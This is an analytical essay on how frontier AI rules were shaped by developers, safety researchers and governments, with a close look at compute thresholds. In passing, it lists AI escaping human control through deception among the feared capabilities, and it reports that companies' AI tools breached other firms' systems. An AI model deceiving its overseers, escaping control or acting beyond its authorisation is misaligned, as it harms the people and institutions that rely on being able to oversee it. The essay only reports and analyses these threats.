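# The co-production of frontier AI governance by developers, safety researchers and states

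## Developers, safety researchers and governments: the background

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, public promises and tests that governments and companies apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. Three groups have been mainly responsible for it: a few companies that train these models, a loose community of researchers who fear that the models could cause a catastrophe, and the governments that began writing rules in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

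A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. This standard rises whenever somebody trains a better model, which makes it awkward to use in a statute. Most US laws on the subject instead define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

### Who the three groups are

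Only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and capital to keep building larger models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Largely the same firms therefore comment on every set of rules, whether in Brussels or Sacramento. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven firms that President Biden convened that July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, alongside Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

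Safety researchers are harder to count. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared belonging to the community with being a progressive or a conservative: shared concerns make a member, and nobody issues a card. The central concern is that advanced AI could end humanity or, short of that, do very large-scale damage. Many members arrived through effective altruism, a movement that emerged at Oxford in the 2010s to put philanthropy on a more reasoned footing and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. The community includes academics from several disciplines, and it also includes people who build the models at the companies. Frazier counted this in its favour, since people with a great deal to lose from strict rules were among those raising the alarm. A sceptic could take the same fact as a reason to doubt the community's independence.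 (Frazier directed a Center for Law and AI Risk at the time, so this was not a distant observer's view.)

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in this community than elsewhere. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety covers harm from ordinary use, including discrimination and bias. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, it meant preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Vice President Kamala Harris argued for the broader meaning at the British government's 2023 AI summit, asking whether a deepfake is not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with it. The frontier AI laws that US states later passed use "safety" in roughly SB 1047's sense.

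Governments came to AI governance with little technical capacity of their own. The US government's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was called CAISSI by late 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). State legislatures have even fewer resources. Officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do mostly have to rely on the company that trained it, or on researchers the company has given access.

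The three groups also share people. CSIS gives the example of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that shaped California's next attempt at a law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out that law, had thirteen writers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, two to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and one to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the study's advisory group had gone to OpenAI. These moves are decent evidence that the pool of people who do this work is small and that all three groups hire from it, though they are poor evidence that anyone's earlier analysis leaned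 towards their new employer.

### What the companies promised and tested

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer names the severe risks it tests for and says what it will do when a model shows them. OpenAI (2023) described its Preparedness Framework, then still in development, in an update for the British summit. The company published the framework in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

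Such a document centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, a developer might decide in advance that the threshold is the ability to give useful step-by-step guidance to someone with no laboratory training. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer might tighten security around the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), add filters on what the model will answer, or withhold the model.

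The test in that sequence is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network. Ordinary benchmarks measure useful work. Companies were working on dangerous-capability evaluations before any US law called for them. In *Moving AI governance forward* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to keep investing in ways to assess dangerous capabilities, which it gave as an example of research that "can help inform regulation". Three years later, the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

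A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, seven companies made eight such commitments, including promises to test models before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so they covered nothing then on the market. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this explicit targeting of frontier models as notable.

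Critics immediately pointed out gaps in the commitments. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called for deadlines, audits and monitoring. The accord of September 2026 partly addresses the call for audits. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them and form a board committee to read the results. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. NPR also reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Two administrations with very different views of AI regulation thus chose nearly the same instrument, and both based its contents partly on what the companies were already doing.

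### From 2023 to 2026

Eight more companies joined the first seven in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most of the chronology from there comes from CSIS. That autumn Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the source of the compute threshold in later US bills, and the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024, around a second summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU enacted its AI Act in June, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 the Trump administration turned to deregulation, and in December it ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. But Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul of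 New York signed the RAISE Act in December. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Federal interest in testing then revived. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that had agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for such access, and the hacking tests followed in August.

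The revived testing has been hard for outsiders to follow. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not released the framework it finalised in August. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Without the framework, outsiders cannot check how far the federal tests differ from the ones the companies already ran on themselves.

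### The question of who made the rules

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four duties appear in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the risks of its models and act to reduce them. The companies' own policies already included much the same duties. The state bills that required little more than this became law. The most demanding bill, SB 1047, failed. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would also have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Other bills lost their strictest provisions before they were signed. Legislators removed a provision from an early version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models.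 In July 2025, SB 53 was amended to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text dropped that requirement.

The pattern rests on few cases, and they are not independent. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", because after California settled on a text, New York's bill shifted rapidly towards it. If so, two laws with nearly the same content are closer to one observation than to two. Illinois broke the pattern by passing SB 315 with mandatory third-party audits, which New York had dropped after fierce opposition. Measures that go beyond industry practice can therefore pass, though they rarely have.

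The modest bills may have won because legislators codified good practice. Ziosi's co-authors, led by Scott Singer, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while the state checks their claims. If that approach is right, a law that resembles company practice is doing what its drafters intended. But this explanation assumes that company practice was good, and in 2025 it was at best uneven. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, in which the best developer scored 34 percent. It also cites the 2025 index of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven firms reported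 substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Both organisations grade strictly, and the companies may have improved since.

A harsher explanation is regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The charge dates back to the time of the commitments. In July 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing regime for highly capable models, and Claims Journal (2023) reported fears that such rules would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. California instead passed a disclosure law that, by CSIS's account, covers only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In 2026 one could make nearly the opposite complaint, that the rules require too little of large companies rather than too much of small ones. Either could be capture,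 but the two claims need different evidence. CSIS documents industry opposition to particular clauses, but a vote count cannot show whether the public was worse off without them.

It is also possible that the parties defined the problem and wrote the rules together. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses the term co-production for the way that knowledge of the world and ways of governing it take shape jointly. CSIS describes something similar when it attributes the convergence to "coevolution". In its account, the texts developed in parallel between late 2023 and 2025 rather than the EU exporting its rules to America, with the same companies, academics and civil-society groups working on many of them and, in some cases, the same philanthropic funders supporting those groups. Co-production also includes how the risks were defined. Somebody had to decide that the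 danger to legislate against was a biological weapon or a cyberattack rather than a discriminatory hiring tool, and that a company's own test result counts as knowledge of that danger.

Companies and legislatures also influence each other. State laws had already incorporated company practice when, in June 2026, OpenAI proposed those laws as a model for Congress. Its plan for federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, starts from the "emerging consensus" in state laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the plan appeared a day after the White House's order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House.

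That sequence fits co-production well, but so would many others, which limits how much the concept can explain. Co-production also does not rule out capture, because companies and researchers could define a danger together and still settle on a definition that suits the companies.

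## What co-production means and how to test it

Co-production needs a tighter definition before anyone can check it against the record. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, argued that how people know and represent the world is "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". On this view, two familiar accounts of science and politics are incomplete. The first, that scientists establish the facts and officials act on them, leaves out the social work of establishing facts. The second, that powerful people get the science that suits their interests, leaves out how they came to see something as in their interest.

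Jasanoff illustrates the point with an episode from William Storey's history of sugar in colonial Mauritius. In the 1920s and 1930s, small planters there did well out of Uba, a heavy cane with less sucrose than the varieties on the large plantations, because the factories paid by weight. After sugar prices fell, the factories announced in 1937 that they would cut the price they paid for Uba by 15 percent. The planters rioted and the island's economy came to a standstill. The British government supplied new hybrid canes, whose high yields largely ended the dispute. It also created a board to arbitrate between planters and factories. The board stopped unlawful deductions, but it also used chemical analysis to show that the small planters' canes were poorer in sucrose, which strengthened the case for paying them less.

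The plant, the payment rules and the measurement of sucrose all changed together, and it is hard to explain any one of these changes without the others. One could also call this science solving a political problem, or a colonial government using science to keep control, and both descriptions are accurate but incomplete.

### Two strands and four pathways

Jasanoff divides research on co-production into two strands, constitutive and interactional. Constitutive studies examine how something new becomes a thing that people can name, measure and take for granted. Clark Miller's chapter in the book is about climate, which used to mean the sum of many local weather patterns. Once people framed it as a single global system, they also had a rationale for global institutions to study and govern it.

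Interactional studies look at disputes in a world that people have already divided into science and politics. Jasanoff's main example is Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of the quarrel between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes in seventeenth-century England. Boyle claimed to have established facts with an air pump, and Hobbes objected that the facts were only as good as the authority of the man running the pump. Shapin and Schaffer concluded that the quarrel was also about what sort of person could claim power because others trusted his knowledge. Whether a company's test of its own model should satisfy a regulator is a fairly close modern counterpart, because it is a question about both the evidence and whom to believe.

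Jasanoff wrote in 2004 that co-production usually follows four pathways: making identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Fitting later AI cases to these pathways is therefore an interpretation, and most of the writers who documented the cases had other aims.

Identities come first in her list because redefining who people are is a common way to restore order when knowledge is unsettled. "AI safety researcher" is a recent identity. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took shape as formal fields from the mid-2010s, but from different origins. Safety researchers began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ethics researchers came from older traditions of studying what algorithms do to society, and their field grew as deployed systems caused visible harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify relations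 between the two groups on a range from "radical confrontation" to "critical bridging". A government that wants advice on AI safety therefore has to decide which of these researchers to consult.

Institutions make such decisions durable because they certify some kinds of knowledge and ignore others. In 2023 Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, along with a plan to recruit AI researchers into government. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, these plans made clear what kind of knowledge the government wanted and from whom. In America, academics and civil-society leaders pressed for a wider range of expertise. They advised that evaluating models takes social scientists as well as computer scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with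 Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

A discourse is a shared way of talking about a problem. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed how leading generative AI companies use wording in their public safety documents to establish authority, responsibility and legitimacy. Legislators who adopt that discourse may also adopt an assumption about who is qualified to judge safety.

A representation makes something visible to people who cannot observe it directly, as a map or a census does. The 10^26 threshold in US law does this for officials, who cannot see how dangerous a model is by looking at it but can read a count of operations. Tests are representations too, and running them can create new groups of people as well as new knowledge. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* uses its title phrase for the temporary groups that form when members of the public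 take part in organised evaluations of generative AI. This is probably the closest of all these cases to Jasanoff's own thinking.

### Two other meanings of the word

Most people will not associate the word "co-production" with Jasanoff's meaning. Nerlich (2015) traces an early use to the film industry in 1959 and quotes Jasanoff's joke that the everyday sense is "Miramax co-production", the kind listed in a film's closing credits.

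In public administration, co-production means that citizens help to deliver a service, as when residents work with the police to keep a street safe. Scholars often credit this usage to the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In sustainability research, co-production means that researchers design and carry out studies together with the people who will use the results. *Principles for knowledge co-production in sustainability research* (2020) reports that funders and scientific organisations widely believe sustainability research works best this way. Miller and Wyborn, in *Co-production in global sustainability*, call confusion between the definitions a core challenge for anyone applying the idea. Wyborn, Datta and colleagues, in *Co-Producing Sustainability*, reviewed all three literatures in the hope that sustainability scientists would learn from the other two.

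The other two senses of co-production recommend something, whereas Jasanoff's is a way of analysing what happened. *Ecologies of co-production in the Anthropocene* (Honeybun-Arnolda, 2024) describes the analytical approach as "normatively agnostic". The American listening session was co-production in the participatory sense simply because the government's institute heard from outsiders. It would count in Jasanoff's sense only if the advice changed what the institute accepted as evidence, or who had the standing to produce it. A rule that three companies and two officials wrote in a closed room could also qualify in Jasanoff's sense, so saying that companies and governments co-produced a law does not imply that the law is good.

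### Boundaries, and the law that always arrives late

One related idea is boundary-work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for people's efforts to separate science from everything else, and so to decide who may speak with its authority. Michael Lynch's chapter in Jasanoff's book shows lawyers and witnesses doing this in court through the mundane task of going through an expert's résumé.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) seems to contain a good example of boundary-work, though that is an interpretation rather than the paper's own finding. The paper starts by defining AI safety simply, as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but the paper presents evidence that members of the community often treat some research that fits it as marginal or as a different subject. The paper also states what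 is at stake, including whose concerns are heard when institutions discuss AI safety.

A boundary object, a term from Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, is something that several groups can use together while each understands it differently. Wang applies the term to AI safety. In Biden's Executive Order 14110, safety covers civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models, so people with quite different worries could support the order. Wang also warns that the safety label can make export controls on chips, which are mostly about competition with China, pass as protection against catastrophe. The possibility that an arms race makes catastrophe more likely is then left out of the discussion.

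David Guston's concept of boundary organizations, bodies that serve and answer to both science and politics, is a related metaphor. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* argues that such metaphors, as used in international relations, fit poorly with how the people involved interact. The same criticism can be made of their use in AI governance, where a person can advise a legislature and be working for a developer a few months later.

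The "law-lag narrative" is Jasanoff's name for the story that technology races ahead while law struggles to catch up. The story is convenient for companies, whoever tells it, because if lawmakers are always behind, the companies developing the technology seem like the natural choice to write the rules. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm applied the idea to AI in their 2023 New Atlantis article *How the State Built This AI Moment*. Among other targets, they criticized a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of models beyond GPT-4. They replied that governments had been issuing strategies to promote AI since at least 2017, that the US National Science Foundation had just put $140 million into seven AI research institutes, and that the EU had convened a 52-member expert group on AI, at least 26 of them with ties to large technology firms.

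That is good evidence that governments helped to build the industry, but weaker evidence that they were ready to regulate its most capable products. Doezema and Frahm themselves report that the first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose AI, partly because of company lobbying, and CSIS describes how the EU later scrambled to cover generative models. Jasanoff makes the more moderate claim that law leads technology about as often as it follows.

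### Objections to the idea

Critics can fairly complain that co-production describes without explaining. Jasanoff concedes much of this, calling it an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, rather than a full theory with laws and predictions. She defends it as a way to answer "how" questions that causal models tend to leave out. This defence is most convincing where the book compares countries. John Carson's chapter compares how France and the United States used intelligence testing, which began in France. Americans, who publicly disavow hierarchies of merit and run their schools locally, adopted standardised, privately administered tests to sort people. The French relied instead on a national system of schooling and examinations. Because the same science was available in both countries, political culture can help explain why they used it differently, an inference that a single case could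 not support.

A more damaging objection is that the idea seems to fit every case. If knowledge and society are always entangled, we learn nothing by finding them entangled in a particular case. Jasanoff anticipated this and conceded that it would be "cold comfort" if co-production meant only that people construct both knowledge and society. She answers that co-production follows patterned pathways, the four described above. But she also describes identities, institutions, discourses and representations as basic to all current social thought, and it is difficult to imagine a law that involves none of them. The objection seems largely right about the idea as it stands, and the remedy is to say in advance what would count against it.

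Co-production can also obscure responsibility, because if everybody made the rules together, perhaps nobody in particular has to answer for a missing clause. Jasanoff makes a similar complaint about the sociologist Bruno Latour, in whose networks of people and things it is hard to see who won and who lost. She proposes studying the alternatives that people discarded, since power depends as much on those as on the views that prevailed. This can be done for AI laws. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and the dates when that requirement was introduced and removed are known. Somebody lobbied against it in between, but a writer can use the idiom of co-production without finding out who.

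Responsibility is harder to assign when the participants understand how co-production works. Jasanoff asks whether co-production is only an analyst's category or also a strategy people use, and she thinks the European Environment Agency used it that way to some extent. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a definition of danger before officials have their own.

### What would count as evidence

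A usable test must be able to show that co-production did not occur. The table sets out the evidence one would expect in documents, staff and legal or technical categories if influence ran only one way, and if companies and governments changed each other. The test adapts Jasanoff's ideas, but she does not propose a test herself.

| Trace | From companies to the state | From the state to companies | Co-production |
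|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A company text comes first and the law repeats its substance; the company then has little to change | A law or order comes first and companies rewrite their policies to comply | Each side revises its texts in response to the other, and the result differs from what either first proposed |
| Staff | Company employees advise or join the government, which had no view of its own | Officials define a task and companies hire people to carry it out | The same people work on both sides, and a type of expert emerges whom both come to rely on |
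| Categories | Officials adopt a company's definition of a danger unchanged | Companies measure something only because a law names it | Officials need the companies' test to apply the legal category, and the category changes what companies test |

Changes in categories should carry the most weight as evidence, because Jasanoff's idea is meant to identify changes in what counts as a danger or as proof of safety. Shared wording and job moves are weaker evidence, since wording is easy to copy and people change jobs for many reasons.

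It also separates co-production from bargaining, which is the most likely source of false positives. In a bargain, both sides know what they want, agree on most of the facts and compromise. Each influences the other, but neither changes how it understands the problem. CSIS thinks the Seoul commitments of 2024 probably came out of several rounds of negotiation with companies in the preceding weeks, which sounds like a bargain. Its term "coevolution" could also describe bargaining, because it refers to governments that weigh safety against innovation and competition, and companies that bear the costs of regulation and want public trust. Both have fairly fixed interests and adjust to each other, so treating "coevolution" as a synonym for co-production would assume what the test is meant to establish.

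A statute and a company policy can also resemble each other because they drew on a common source. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Safety cases were standard in aviation and nuclear power before anyone applied them to AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If a statute and a company policy both called for one, each might have borrowed the idea from aviation.

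In the staff row, the labels "companies" and "the state" leave out the researchers. Anthropic developed the first safety framework, in September 2023, with METR, an organisation that evaluates models, so a government that copied it would be copying both a company and a research group. Peter Haas's term "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs and a policy aim, may suit such people better than either label. Much of their influence will also be informal, for example through conversations between former colleagues, most of which an organisation chart would not show. Lidskog and Sundqvist (2015), in *When Does Science Matter?*, argue that studies of science and policy concentrate too much on formal organisational design and should pay more attention to informal factors.

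Some evidence already points towards one-way influence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they used stories about AI's past and future to make some forms of regulation look natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. If senators simply absorbed those stories, the influence was a transfer from companies to the state. Showing co-production would also require evidence that the companies changed their own understanding of the risks, or the tests they ran, because of what senators wanted to know. Hearings are a poor source of such evidence because witnesses are there to persuade.

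The security clauses in frontier AI laws illustrate how the test works. Of the texts CSIS compared, all but Anthropic's proposal require developers to protect their models and weights from theft or unauthorised access. Legislators therefore cannot have copied the requirement from that proposal, but the states may not have invented it either, because the companies' July 2023 commitments already covered unreleased weights. The documents alone cannot establish whose idea that was. Drafts and emails might, but most of them are private, so for many clauses the published record will fit more than one column of the table.

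## How "frontier AI" and its compute threshold became legal categories

The origin of the legal category "frontier model" is unusually well documented. A single white paper from July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), contains the category's name, a list of the dangers that justify it and the compute threshold that now defines it. The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) The paper cites earlier work from the same year, by Toby Shevlane and others, that had already used "frontier AI" in a slightly different sense.

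"Frontier AI Regulation" gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, causing catastrophic harm by hacking, and evading human control. The definition covers models that "could" have such capabilities because many of the proposed precautions come before anyone knows what a model can do. According to the paper, no model then in use had reached that level. It also excludes narrow models, such as one that only searches for toxic molecules, on the view that a more specific law would handle them better.

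Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. The rest came mostly from universities and policy institutes, including Harvard, Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Three of the six who led the work were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the paper was not outside advice. It was not a company position either, as it carries a notice that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it.

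The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts and governments would set safety standards, developers would register and report their work so that regulators could see it, and some authority would enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing the release of models or even their development. Of the three, reporting has been adopted most in America, where California's SB 53 requires extensive reporting but no licence.

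### How the word and the number travelled

Governments and companies soon adopted the term. That same month, the White House commitments used the "industry frontier" to define their scope, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum. In November, the governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI.

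President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which he signed two days before that summit opened, used a different name. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) covers the "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples, all of which also appear in the white paper: weapons that non-experts could make, powerful hacking, and escape from human control. The white paper's fourth example, disinformation, is not in the order. Both texts describe the escape as occurring "through means of deception" and obfuscation. The shared wording seems more likely to be borrowed than coincidental, but the drafters could have taken it from the paper, from one of its authors or from an earlier text.

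The compute threshold has a similar history. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold above which a model might be dangerous. They seem to have chosen it mainly because, by the estimates they cited, nobody had yet used that much compute to train a model. They didn't recommend a particular definition and found none of their options fully satisfying. Less than four months later, the executive order included the same number and required companies to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests.

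The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate one for computing clusters able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. All of these thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined technical conditions. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but legislators in California had already copied the 10^26 threshold.

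| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None for models above the line |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 for the heaviest duties, 10^23 for basic ones | The EU's AI Office can add smaller models |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 spent fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |
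| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue test like California's |

The figures for Europe and New York come from CSIS, which also reports that the American threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. They settled on a threshold ten times lower.

SB 1047's $100 million test also has a precedent in the white paper, which estimated in a footnote that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more. The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, gave that power to a new Frontier Model Division. New York's act at first used SB 1047's two tests and added a lower-cost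 category for "distilled" models, which are small models trained on a larger model's output. CSIS suspects that legislators were thinking of R1, a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators later dropped the category, and the amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

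SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model above a compute threshold, so even a harmless model can qualify, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. The white paper had defined frontier models by their potential danger and used compute as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. A federal bill of July 2026, Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also uses California's terms frontier model, frontier developer and frontier AI framework.

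The influence looks mostly one-way. Officials took a category that researchers and company staff had proposed and simplified it into one that lawyers could apply. The texts contain no evidence that the legal threshold then changed what companies measured or how they understood the danger.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 is approximate: for each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to process it, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only those in use.

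For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU threshold and 10 percent below the American one. The same model would reach the American threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

But the formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53 counts the compute used for both toward its threshold, along with compute for any other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

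That clause matters more than it would have in 2023. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) reports that pretraining took roughly 99 percent of the compute when thresholds first appeared, and that by 2025 observers estimated the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total. If the share is 10 percent, the 15-trillion-token model's total is 9 × 10^25 divided by 0.9, or exactly 10^26, and the model is not covered because the law applies only above that figure. At 20 percent, the total is 1.125 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A developer could also release a model below the threshold and exceed it a few months later with an upgrade.

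Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the count should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point. SB 53's definition mentions neither. Two honest engineers could therefore reach different totals for the same model, and a company close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower one. States with the same threshold could also end up covering different models if they count compute differently.

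### How many models are over the line

Public estimates put very few models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, counted three in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, a range covered by the EU's heaviest duties but not by the American laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no model exceeds the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude beyond the current generation. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, since all three of its models were released before SB 53 became law.

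Epoch's count is probably too low. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and for some models they have too little information. The three models include none from Google or Anthropic, not even Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House a month earlier. It is much more likely that outsiders could not estimate these companies' compute well than that all their models were small. CSIS's inference from the count that SB 53 would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI therefore seems unreliable. The law will not settle the matter either, because the report that a developer must publish with each new frontier model has to give its release date, languages and intended uses, but need not state its training compute.

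### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Wang objects that people who talk about existential safety talk about humanity as a whole and hardly ask who is being harmed now. His examples include discriminatory hiring algorithms and the automation of social services, both of which did damage long before ChatGPT. A compute threshold automatically excludes such systems because they need a minute fraction of 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider policy and also called for urgent action on present harms. That is a fair answer if legislatures do both, but a weaker one if they have time for only one AI bill a year and the frontier bill is the one that already has a definition and a compute threshold.

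The category also concentrates attention on a handful of companies. This was intentional, but the white paper warned that regulators would depend on those companies for expertise, which could bias the rules in the industry's favour, and that licensing could concentrate power in the firms that held licences.

A more technical complaint is that training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Governor Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. OpenAI's o1, released the same month, seemed to support his point. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when given more compute to do so, which does not count towards a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat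 many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They also know of no finding that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

The white paper had anticipated part of this. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula, as governments adjust sums for inflation. California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train models well behind the leading ones, and regulators with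 few technical staff will have to oversee them all.

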